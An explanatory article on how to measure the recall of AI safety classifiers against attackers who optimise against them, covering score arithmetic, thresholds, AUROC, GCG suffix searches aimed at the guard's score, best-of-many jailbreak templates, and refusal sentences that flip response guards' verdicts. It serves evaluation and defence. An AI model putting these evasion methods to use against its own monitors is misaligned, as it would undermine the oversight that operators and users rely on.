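# Measuring the recall of AI safety classifiers when attackers optimise against the classifier

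## How a safety classifier scores text and what recall measures

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that takes text sent to or produced by a language model and estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. Companies place guards around chatbots to stop harmful requests and to catch harmful answers before a user receives them. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI have released guards that anyone can download, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten such models. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that a guard flags, and it is commonly measured on a fixed set of harmful prompts. If an attacker searches for extra text that lowers the guard's estimate, the same request may get through, and recall on the fixed set then overstates the protection.

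### Placement and design

A guard can sit before the chat model, after it, or in both places. A guard before the model checks the user's prompt, and a flagged prompt never reaches the chat model. A guard after the model checks the response, usually together with the prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and chat models mostly supply it. The guard, built at Meta, uses one model for both tasks, with different wording in its instructions. An operator who runs a guard in both places can block an exchange if either guard flags it. This catches more, but it also raises more false alarms. Two guards that each wrongly flag 1% of safe exchanges can together block up to 2% of them.

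Most guards follow one of two designs. The first is an encoder with a classification head. The encoder processes the whole text at once and condenses it into a single list of numbers. The head, a small linear layer, turns that list into one raw score, or logit, per label. LeanGuard, which Na (2026) trained and released in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, is a current example with 395 million parameters and three heads. In a single pass, one head predicts whether the request is harmful, another whether the chat model complied, and the third whether the response is harmful.

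The second design is a language model fine-tuned to write its verdict as text. Inan and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation, and trained it to output "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, here a whole word. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is a current model in the same series. Some newer guards write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, which affects their scores considerably.

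Language-model guards are flexible, since an operator can change the list of categories in the instructions, but they are slow. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces an encoder guard, argues that they use billions of parameters for what is essentially a classification problem. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) timed both designs on the same machine. Llama Guard 4 had median latencies of 718 to 917 milliseconds, while two encoders they had fine-tuned stayed below 20 milliseconds.

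### From two logits to an unsafe probability

Both designs end in the same arithmetic. Call the logit for the unsafe label u and the logit for the safe label s. The standard way to turn logits into probabilities, the softmax function, exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

P = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(u) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the two logits. With the margin m defined as u − s,

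P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

P is the unsafe probability. When the logits are equal, m is 0 and P is 0.5. When the unsafe logit is higher by 4, exp(−4) is about 0.018, so P = 1/1.018, or 0.98. When it is lower by 4, P is 0.02.

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers take the probabilities of the two label tokens and rescale them to sum to 1. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning's Razor* and found that the two usually summed to nearly 1 already. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard, uses "Yes" and "No" as labels and adds up the probabilities of spelling variants of each. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) instead computes the log probability of the text itself under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe", and takes the difference. This still gives one number per text, so an operator can set a cut-off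 on it.

The curve that links m to P is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Raising m from 0 to 4 moves P from 0.5 to 0.98, but raising it from 4 to 8 moves P only to 0.9997. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which is about simulated consumer choices rather than guards, recommends working with the margin because, when P is near 0 or 1, a sizeable change in the model's score can produce only a tiny change in P. Two texts that both show as "1.00" may have margins several units apart.

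### Threshold, recall and false positives

The operator sets a threshold, and the guard flags any text whose P is at or above it. The default is usually 0.5, which is the same as flagging whenever m is at least 0. Two rates describe the guard's performance at a given threshold on a set of texts with known labels. Recall is the fraction of unsafe texts that the guard flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of safe texts that it flags.

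Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never reduce them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports results at two thresholds for a guard built on BERT, an older encoder. At a threshold of 0.48, recall was 86%, and 93% of the texts the guard flagged were unsafe. At 0.13, recall was 100%, but only 63% of flagged texts were unsafe. Together with the accuracy figures in the same table, these numbers imply that the false-positive rate rose from 6% to 59%. A chatbot that refused more than half of its harmless requests would be impractical. A recall figure is therefore of little use without the false-positive rate, and an operator's choice of threshold should depend as much on how many missed unsafe texts and false alarms it can tolerate as on the model.

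Recall also depends on the test set and on who labelled it. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B, Alibaba's guard, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts written for the study. Most of the new prompts were harmful requests in a professional or academic framing, and none had been tuned against the guard. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside. The new set is small, but its margin of error of about 8 points is far too small to explain the 57-point gap. Jeon and colleagues had seven automated judges vote on about 563,000 exchanges and measured agreement of roughly 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. With so little agreement, a classifier's measured recall can depend heavily on which judge decides what is "truly unsafe".

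### Fixing the false-positive rate, and why AUROC is not enough

Because the threshold changes both rates, a fair comparison between guards has to fix one of them, as recall at a fixed false-positive rate does. Evaluators find the lowest threshold at which the guard flags no more than, say, 1% of safe texts, then measure the share of unsafe texts that score at or above it. The 1% figure has a practical basis. Chegini and colleagues argue that deployed classifiers often have to stay below it because a guard that blocks 10% of ordinary queries drives people away.

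The other common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A guard that scores texts at random has an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that ranks every unsafe text above every safe text has an AUROC of 1.

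AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. For example, a classifier that ranks 2% of safe texts above every unsafe text and the other 98% below every unsafe text has an AUROC of 0.98. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero, because any threshold low enough to flag one unsafe text also flags that 2% of safe texts.

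Classifiers with similar AUROCs can have very different recall. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card covers a family of small encoders that look for jailbreaks and injected instructions in prompts. The first version had an AUROC of 0.987 and recall of 21.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. The 86-million-parameter second version had an AUROC of 0.998 and recall of 97.5% at the same rate, an improvement Meta attributes to a new loss function used in training. Jeon and colleagues tested two encoders, and the one with the higher AUROC (0.939 against 0.929) had the lower recall at its chosen threshold, 57.8% against 85.4%. The encoder with higher recall also raised many more false alarms, and AUROC alone would not have shown either difference.

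### Scores crowded near 0 and 1

The LeanGuard study shows that recall can fall sharply at a strict threshold even when no one is attacking the classifier. Na compared LeanGuard, an encoder, with GuardReasoner-1B, which is about three times its size and reasons before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner-1B's developers trained it on the same collection of examples. The two had almost equal F1 scores, 82.9 for LeanGuard and 82.05 for GuardReasoner-1B. F1 is a standard average of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe. Na then swept the threshold to reach a false-positive rate of 1%. At that setting, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and GuardReasoner-1B's was 10.1%, which means that GuardReasoner-1B missed about nine in ten unsafe texts.

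Na's explanation is that the reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose there are 10,000 safe texts. A 1% limit on false positives allows the guard to flag 100 of them. If 300 of them score above 0.99, the threshold must also be above 0.99, in the narrow band where most of the unsafe texts score. Recall then depends on how well the guard orders texts within that band, and a guard that gives nearly every text an extreme score may order them hardly better than chance. No threshold can separate texts with exactly the same score.

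Stretching the scores out, or replacing P with m, does not improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because that recall depends only on the order of the texts, which stays the same. The exception is rounding. If software has stored P as 1.000 for a thousand texts, going back to the margins recovers distinctions that the rounding erased. Extreme scores are not harmful in themselves, but safe texts that the guard confidently scores as unsafe are. A guard that scored every unsafe text at 0.999 and every safe one at 0.001 would separate them perfectly.

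There is an obvious objection to the comparison, which is that the two guards differ in architecture, size and pretraining as well as in whether they reason. Na concedes this. Chegini and colleagues had already run something closer to a controlled test, in which they took a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters and switched the reasoning on and off:

| Fine-tuned Llama guard, average over nine safety test sets | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
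|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |

With reasoning on, the same model had a recall of 76.9% at the default threshold but flagged 15.3% of safe texts. Chegini and colleagues also tracked the unsafe probability token by token during the reasoning. In one example, the probability for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99%, and the average score of wrongly flagged texts rose steadily. This makes Na's reading fairly convincing, at least for guards fine-tuned to reason in this way.

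### From bypass rate to recall under attack

An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker finds by search and appends to a request to change a model's output. The attacker may search for a suffix that changes the chat model's answer, the guard's unsafe probability, or both.

Experiments with such suffixes often give their result as a bypass rate: among the unsafe texts that the guard flags when clean, the share that it no longer flags under attack. The conversion to recall is short. Start with N unsafe texts and clean recall R, meaning recall with nothing added, so that the guard flags R × N of them. If the bypass rate is b, then (1 − b) × R × N stay flagged. Dividing by N gives

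recall under attack = clean recall × (1 − bypass rate)

If a guard flags 900 of 1,000 unsafe prompts, its recall is 90%. An attack with a 60% bypass rate gets 540 of those 900 past the guard, which then flags only 360, so recall falls to 36%.

The formula assumes that the guard still misses the 100 prompts it missed when clean. Adding a suffix could change that, because odd-looking text can itself trigger a guard. If the suffix caused the guard to flag all 100, recall would be 46%, so the formula understates recall by at most 10 percentage points in this example. The assumption holds exactly if the attacker can send the original prompt whenever it already works. It can fail in experiments that attach a suffix to every prompt, where it is better to count the flagged texts directly.

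Bypass rate alone can rank guards in the wrong order, because it leaves out clean recall. A guard with clean recall of 50% and a bypass rate of 20% has 40% recall under attack, while one with clean recall of 95% and a bypass rate of 50% has 47.5%. The threshold must also be the same before and after the attack, because raising it lowers clean recall and reduces how far the attacker has to push each score. At the strict setting where Na measured clean recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard, a bypass rate of 60% would reduce recall to about 18%.

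## What makes an attack adaptive to the guard

Recall under attack depends on which attack the evaluator runs. An attacker may tune a suffix until a chat model agrees to help, without using the guard's output. That suffix might fool the guard by accident, leave its score unchanged, or look odd enough for the guard to flag it. If the attacker tunes the suffix on the guard's own score, the test is much harder. Researchers use "adaptive" loosely, for fixed texts as well as searches, so this section starts with what a search is meant to change.

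### One search, three objectives

An automated search needs a number to reduce, which researchers call the loss. An attacker who faces a chat model behind a guard has three obvious choices. The first concerns the chat model alone:

L_chat = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

This loss is low when the chat model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The opening matters because language models that have started an unsafe answer tend to carry on with it, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, point out. The second loss concerns the guard alone, and is simply its unsafe probability:

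L_guard = P(request + suffix)

The margin m would also do, since P rises and falls with it. The third is a weighted sum of the two, with weights α and β that the attacker picks:

L_both = α × L_chat + β × L_guard

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the loss, to propose swaps of individual tokens in the suffix. It then computes the actual loss for the proposals, keeps a swap that reduces it, and repeats until the budget runs out. Zou et al. used GCG to make a compliant opening likely, but the procedure is the same whatever the loss measures. *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) applied GCG to guards. The paper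 tested 15 models: 13 guards, and a general-purpose Mistral model with two different sets of instructions.

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares the first and third objectives. The guard was an ordinary language model instructed to classify text as harmful or not. With Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, as both the guard and the model under attack, a suffix tuned only on the chat model produced compliance on 95% of harmful requests without the guard and on almost none with it. A suffix tuned on the weighted sum produced compliance on 81% of requests without the guard and 57% with it. When the guard read the response along with the prompt, 21% of requests still got past it and received a compliant answer.

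L_guard is the cleanest choice for measuring recall, because recall concerns the guard alone. It does not measure harm, since the chat model may still refuse a request that a suffix gets past the guard. Bassani and Sanchez likewise say that evading a guard does not necessarily yield unsafe information. They do think it plausible that a single suffix could defeat both the guard and the chat model, because they needed very few tokens to defeat the guards and the original GCG attacks on chat models used 20.

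### Non-adaptive, transferred and guard-targeted

An attack is non-adaptive if the attacker settled on it without using the guard under test. Examples are published jailbreak templates and GCG suffixes tuned only on a chat model. A suffix is guard-targeted if the attacker searched for it to lower the probability that the tested guard assigns to "unsafe".

A "transferred" text is one that the attacker optimised on one model and tried on another. A suffix optimised on a chat model and then sent to a guard is both transferred and non-adaptive. So is a suffix tuned on one guard and tried, unchanged, on a second guard that the attacker never had in mind. If the attacker tuned the suffix on the first guard as a stand-in for the second, a report of the result should name both the guard used for tuning and the guard the attacker meant to evade.

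A simple way to classify a doubtful case is to imagine running the attack again against a different guard. If the attacker would end up with the same text, the attack was not adaptive to the original guard.

An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular defence. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) assembled 1,012 suffix attacks from five families for each chat model they studied. One family adds a loss term that rewards readable text, which helps against filters that flag improbable strings of words. Those suffixes are adaptive to such filters but not to Llama Guard. Only a subset of the 200 GCG suffixes were also optimised to evade Llama Guard.

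Alshaalan and Rodrigues write that the guard-targeted suffixes lower Llama Guard's recall compared with tests on non-adaptive attacks. That is likely, but the recall they report, 85% for the first version of Llama Guard and 67% for the second, is for a mixed stream containing 724 attacks, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from the guard-targeted part. Adding more chat-model suffixes to the stream would change recall even if the guard stayed the same.

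Non-adaptive attacks can still be harmful. Brown and colleagues tested suffixes tuned only on chat models against Llama Guard 2 and moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The services recognised most of the harmful requests without a suffix, but with one attached, some did only a few percentage points better than no defence.

An adversarial suffix can also make a guard more likely to flag a prompt. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of 100 safe requests on their own, but flagged 88 when Brown and colleagues attached a suffix tuned on Vicuna. They are unsure how a guard should treat such prompts, and flagging them is defensible. But a guard that reacts to how a suffix looks can score very well on suffixes of that kind and still miss one that looks different.

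### What the attacker can see

The least access an attacker can usefully have is the verdict alone, flagged or not flagged, and operators can rarely hide it. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts to the whole system. They note that this attacker sees the model's answer when the guard lets a prompt through and can infer a block when it does not. An attacker can search using only verdicts, though slowly. A search can also run without gradients. For the benchmark *Poly-Guard* (2025), a language model repeatedly revised appended text using feedback from the model under attack.

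Access to the score makes the search easier because the attacker can see partial progress. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change to the suffix lowers P from 0.98 to 0.90. The verdict is the same, so an attacker who sees only verdicts would have no reason to keep the change, while one who sees scores would build on it.

Gradients give the attacker still more information, since one computation estimates the effects of many possible token swaps. Computing them requires the guard's weights, which are free to download for many guards. As of February 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B had been downloaded more than 1.2 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which was 56% of all downloads of the guards that Bassani and Sanchez tested. An attacker who knows that a service runs that model unmodified can run the same computations on it as the operator.

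Knowledge of the defence is separate from all three. It includes which guard the operator runs, what threshold it uses, whether it checks prompts or responses, and what other filters run alongside it. An attacker with no access to the guard can use this knowledge to choose a substitute model to attack. Without it, even an attacker with full gradients can end up optimising against the wrong component.

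An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the best attack available with access to gradients is at least as strong as the best one available with verdicts alone, given the same budget. If a search using only verdicts defeats a guard, an attacker with the weights could defeat it too, but a guard that withstands such a search may still fail against one that uses gradients. The relevant access is what the search had, which can differ from what the evaluator uses to score the results. For example, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured Llama Guard through its fixed verdicts, with no adjustable threshold, but some of their suffixes came from a search that lowered the probability it assigned to "unsafe".

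### The precedent in image classification

The demand for adaptive tests predates chatbots. In the 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Others proposed defences but often tested them on attacks built for undefended classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered images and defeated all ten with new loss functions that took the detector into account. Their approach is the closest precedent for the guard-targeted suffix.

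In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker, which hid the weakness without removing it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to run adaptive evaluations. Those evaluations were either too weak or not suited to the particular defence.

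Work on language models has partly adopted the practice. Zhang and colleagues trained chat models to discard an unsafe answer and start again, then tested them on three established attacks and a fourth they designed to break this mechanism.

### Ordinary distribution shift

A guard's recall can also fall because the test texts differ from its training texts, even when no attacker has searched for inputs that evade it. Qwen3Guard-8B's drop from 91.0% to 33.8% on Young's new prompts is an example, although Young acknowledges a possible bias toward framings that seemed likely to work.

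Those two percentages measure accuracy, but recall fell by about as much. Young's other totals imply that the guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The guard's higher accuracy on the public prompts is therefore not explained by their larger share of harmless prompts, which was about 500 of 1,300, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. Recall fell even though the new prompts had not been optimised against the guard.

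Adding context to a request can change a guard's verdict even when the request is no harder. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often verdicts changed when queries came with the sort of context that a document-retrieval system adds. Input guards changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and output guards in 8.4%. Most of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

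The Joint Research Centre study is useful here because Bassani and Sanchez ran ordinary alterations and a guard-targeted search on the same 100 unsafe prompts. The table gives their results for Llama Guard 3 8B:

| Change to the 100 unsafe prompts | Guard output used to choose the text | Prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 |
| Typos in keywords, five kinds tried separately | No | 6 to 13 |
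| Typos, most successful kind for each prompt | Yes | 20 |
| Indirect wording, written by hand | No | 32 |
| 84 public jailbreak templates, average | No | 10 |
| 84 public jailbreak templates, most successful for each prompt | Yes | 100 |
| GCG against the guard, one added token | Yes | 54 |
| GCG against the guard, two added tokens | Yes | 95 |
| GCG against the guard, four added tokens | Yes | 100 |

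Across all 15 models, one token from the search raised the average share of missed prompts from about 7% to 44.5%. Whether an attack is adaptive depends on how the attacker chose the text, not on how well it worked. In the table, hand-written indirect wording, chosen without feedback from the guard, lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's recall more than typos chosen using its verdicts. Simple ciphers got past nearly every model without any adaptation.

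Low miss rates on fixed alterations need to be checked against false positives. IBM's Granite Guardian 3 8B missed no unsafe prompts when look-alike characters replaced letters in their keywords, but it also flagged 92 of 100 safe prompts altered the same way, apparently because it had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of an unsafe prompt. When a search optimised the added tokens against the model's own output, the model missed 32 prompts with one added token and 97 with four.

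Bassani and Sanchez caution that 100 blatantly unsafe English prompts are enough to reveal weaknesses but not to establish robustness. The good results in the study are therefore weaker evidence than the bad ones.

### Hard cases

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) presents a small, fast guard and reports that it detected all 60 "GCG-style" prompts at its default threshold of 0.25, with a mean unsafe probability of 0.79. The paper does not explain how the prompts were made. It calls them "token noise" and describes GCG suffixes as things like repeated punctuation. It also says that a set of prompts expanded by back-translation and synonym replacement tests optimisation-based jailbreaks such as GCG, though neither technique optimises anything. The paper states that the evaluation did not include attackers who know the embedding model or the classifier.

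So the 100% figure is at best recall on a non-adaptive attack, and possibly just recall on harmful requests followed by noise. It doesn't measure recall against a suffix tuned on this guard's score. There is also reason to treat the paper's numbers with care, because two of its results conflict. The guard caught none of 60 prompts from another family, which hide a request inside harmless-looking structure, and Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught them all. But they also report that most of those prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would still miss them.

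An attacker can adapt to a guard by picking the best of many ordinary texts. As far as anyone knows, none of the 84 public templates in the Joint Research Centre study was written with Llama Guard 3 8B in mind, and on average they got only 10% of unsafe prompts past it. If the attacker may try all 84 on each request and keep whichever works, every request gets through. This attack is adaptive because it uses the guard's verdicts to choose the text, and a different guard would lead to different choices. It requires 84 queries per request, but no gradients or skill.

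Having 84 templates to choose from helps explain the jump from 10% to 100%. If each template had an independent 10% chance of working on a given request, the chance of all 84 failing would be 0.9^84, or about 1 in 7,000. Real templates do not fail independently, and some guards held up much better. MD-Judge, an academic guard, missed no request even when the attacker could choose among all the templates, but it also flagged 89% of safe requests placed inside them, so it may have been recognising the templates rather than the harmful requests.

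The same recall figure can result from an adaptive attacker or from the way a fixed set of attacks is scored. Evaluators who run a fixed set and count a prompt as missed if any attack succeeds are reporting the worst case for each prompt. This fairly represents an attacker who can try every attack in the set and see the guard's verdicts. The average across attacks is more accurate for an attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback.

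*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard made of several components and reports results for two "adaptive" adversaries. The first appends standard injected instructions from earlier work. These are meant to confuse the guard, but they are fixed and would be the same for any other guard, so the attack is not adaptive by the replacement test. The second repeatedly rewords each prompt to make it less similar to known jailbreaks in the guard's database. This attack does adapt to one component, the database lookup, and it got more prompts past that lookup.

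The guard's overall detection rate nevertheless rose, perhaps because the rewording also removed features that another component relied on or made the prompts more unusual by that component's measure. The search optimised the similarity measure rather than the guard's final decision, so its objective did not penalise such changes. The result shows that one component can compensate for another, but it does not give the guard's recall against an attacker who is trying to lower its overall score.

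An attacker may run the search on the complete system, with the defence installed, and still use only L_chat as the loss, leaving out the guard's score. Whether this search optimises against the guard depends on how the guard is connected to the chat model. If the guard replaces the answer with a refusal whenever P reaches the threshold, a small change in the suffix almost never changes the guard's decision, so the gradient gives no information about how to lower P. If the defence acts inside the chat model, and acts more strongly as its detector's signal grows, the search does receive some information about the detector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) includes a search on the language model Falcon-Mamba with this second kind of defence installed.

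Such an attack is adaptive to the system, because a different defence would have led to a different suffix. It is guard-targeted only if the loss includes the guard's score. If the loss omits that score and the guard still flags every prompt when the search ends, the evaluator cannot tell whether the guard withstood the search or the search put no optimisation pressure on it.

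## Why recall falls when the guard's score is the target

When a search does put pressure on the guard's score, there is a fairly simple argument that recall will fall:

1. Ordinary recall is an average over a fixed collection of texts.
2. A suffix made for a chat model has no particular reason to lower the guard's score, and it may look suspicious to the guard.
3. A guard-targeted search keeps the lowest score it can find among many candidates.
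4. The guard's score responds to added text that leaves the harm unchanged.
5. The attacker only has to get the score below the threshold.

Most of this argument follows from the definitions. The claim it depends on most is that harmless additions change the guard's score. If they didn't, a search could lower the score only by making the request less harmful. The claim about chat-model suffixes explains why non-adaptive tests can miss the problem, but recall could fall even if that claim were wrong.

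### An average over fixed texts

Write c for the threshold expressed as a margin, so that the guard flags a text x when m(x) ≥ c. Then

clean recall = share of unsafe texts x with m(x) ≥ c

adaptive recall = share of unsafe texts x with min over s of m(x + s) ≥ c

Here s ranges over every addition that the attack budget allows, including adding nothing, so the minimum is never above m(x). Adaptive recall therefore can't exceed clean recall, or recall against any single suffix in the set. The definitions don't determine how far adaptive recall falls below clean recall. A real search tries only part of the set and may miss the lowest score, so the measured recall is an upper limit on recall against the best attack within the budget.

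A test set of attacks doesn't measure recall against attackers who optimise against the guard if the people who wrote the attacks never saw it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared several classifiers on attacks written by human testers who had no knowledge of the classifiers and no access to them. Some of the classifiers were probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. Anthropic warns that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is already working on. The comparison shows how the classifiers did on the testers' attacks, but it can't show which would do best against attacks optimised against it.

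### Suffixes made for a chat model

When a GCG search targets only a chat model, it could raise or lower a guard's margin as a side effect.

A suffix may stand out from the rest of a prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues detected many suffixes by tracking how uncertain a chat model was about each next token, though most of these suffixes were tuned only on chat models. The uncertainty often rose when the suffix began and stayed high. They matched the safe prompts to the attacks on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is overall, so improbability alone does not explain the result. A guard trained on jailbreaks could learn a similar cue.

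*From Stories to Features* (2026) suggests another way a suffix could backfire. It compared the internal features of several chat models before and after adding GCG suffixes, and found shifts towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. If a guard fine-tuned from a language model kept such features, the suffix might raise the probability the guard assigns to "unsafe". This is conjecture, because the paper compared chat models rather than guards and did not test whether the shifts had any effect.

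A non-adaptive suffix, which is not optimised against the guard, can still lower the guard's score, as Brown and colleagues' results on commercial moderation services show. But whether such a suffix succeeds or fails is little evidence of what a search on the guard's own score would find.

### The lowest score among many candidates

Suppose each candidate suffix independently has a 1% chance of getting a given text's score below the threshold. An evaluator who tries one suffix per text sees about 1% of the texts get through. If an attacker can try 300 per text against the same guard, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so about 95% of the texts get through.

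The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that each candidate suffix has a 2% chance of working on half of the texts and no chance on the other half. One suffix per text still succeeds 1% of the time on average. With 300 candidates per text, almost all of the vulnerable half get past the guard, since 1 − 0.98^300 is 99.8%. None of the other half do, so the attacker succeeds on about 50% of the texts. The same mean success rate of 1% can therefore lead to very different outcomes under repeated attempts, and distinguishing these outcomes requires results for each text.

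Real candidates tend to succeed on the same texts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) inserted short refusal sentences into harmful responses, one at a time, and measured the share of all harmful responses for which a guard's verdict changed from harmful to unharmful. Dividing this share by each guard's clean recall gives the bypass rates below, for three sentences placed at the start of the response.

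| Guard | Most effective single sentence | Any of the three | Any of the three, if they had worked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 56% | 56% | 79% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 24% | 29% | 46% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 15% | 21% | 35% |

For WildGuard-7B, the two weaker sentences added nothing, because every response that got past the guard with either of them also got past it with the strongest sentence. Extrapolating from one attempt to hundreds with the simple formula would overstate the attacker's success against guards like this one.

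The formula can also err in the other direction, because a search can use earlier scores to choose its next candidate instead of drawing at random. Suppose a text has m = 4, the threshold is 0.5, and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. At each of four positions, exactly one token lowers m by 1.1 and the rest have no effect. The attacker needs all four of these tokens, and a random four-token suffix has a one in a trillion chance of containing them in the right positions. An attacker who sees scores can test the 1,000 options at the first position, keep the one that lowers m, and repeat this at the other positions, which takes at most 4,000 queries in total.

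Token effects in a real guard don't add up this neatly, and a search can get stuck. But even if the guard flags a text with every random suffix an attacker could realistically try, a search that builds on partial progress may quickly find a suffix that makes the guard miss it.

### Added text that leaves the harm unchanged

There is good evidence that many guards' scores track more than harm, which is largely why this matters. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) found that guards often relied on keywords that happened to go with a label in their training data, and that performance dropped when the mix of keywords changed.

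Feng and colleagues traced one such association to its likely source in the training data. WildGuardMix, a public training set, contains 10,651 refusals among its responses to harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard trained on these examples could learn that refusal language means a response is safe, even though a response can open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer.

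The insertion experiment tests this directly, because the harmful text stays the same and only the added sentence varies. WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, newly missed 37.7% of all harmful responses when Feng and colleagues added at least one of the three refusal sentences. Three control sentences of other kinds caused it to miss only 0.7%. An apology alone had a much smaller effect than an apology followed by a complete refusal, so the guard seems to respond more to the refusal than to the extra text.

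This is causal evidence about what changes the verdict, but the evidence that the training data created the weakness is less direct. Two guards trained on a different dataset, with more varied safe responses, missed only about 5% of harmful responses in the same test, close to their miss rates with the control sentences. That fits the explanation, but those guards also differ from WildGuard-7B in other ways.

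Feng and colleagues also disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, in seven guards. With refusal sentences at the start of harmful responses, the average share of responses newly missed fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. They had chosen the components using examples with the sentence at the start, but disabling them also reduced the average from 12.2% to 2.8% when the sentence came at the end.

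The components therefore account for much of the effect, and clean performance barely fell. But the repair targets a shortcut the researchers already knew about, while an attacker who uses the guard's score to guide a search can exploit a shortcut without knowing which one it is.

Added text affects some guards more than others. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put fixed text before or after 300 harmful replies, leaving the replies unchanged. A claim of educational context flipped 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct "unsafe" verdicts (12.3%) to "safe", and nearly all of these flips persisted in three repeated runs. None of the six additions designed to make a harmful reply sound safe flipped more than 0.3% of the correct verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's open guard. Its verdicts varied more than that when it judged the same reply repeatedly.

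A claim of educational context arguably adds meaning as well as changing style, so Zhou and colleagues separately report additions that change only the tone. Those flipped only 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, still several times its measured noise. A moralising sentence at the end had the opposite effect, making the guard flag 16 harmful replies it had previously missed. Added text can therefore raise or lower the score, and a search would keep the additions that lower it.

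Both experiments tested guards that check responses, but an attacker usually controls only the prompt and would have to get the chat model to produce the extra text. The experiments also used only a few readable, unoptimised sentences. They show that added text can change a guard's score while the harm remains, but not how low a search for such text could push the score. The good result for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on nine fixed additions is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a search.

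### Inside guards and inside chat models

The most direct evidence on how guard-targeted suffixes work comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It applied GCG to four classifiers from the BERT family of small encoders and used patching to find which parts of each classifier mattered. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. This makes the evidence causal, at least for these four models. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses gradients.

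In all four, the suffix worked in two stages. First, a signal formed in the early MLP layers at the positions of the suffix tokens. Attention then carried it to the rest of the text through the attention keys at those positions. A key is the part of a token's representation that determines how strongly other positions draw on that token.

Independent searches also converged on the same small set of MLP neurons, which suggests that GCG was exploiting the same weakness each time. The researchers used what those neurons appeared to represent to write readable adversarial examples, and these transferred to NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times larger. The transfer shows that the larger guards share some of the weakness, but whether they process the examples through the same two stages is untested, because the patching covered only the BERT-family classifiers.

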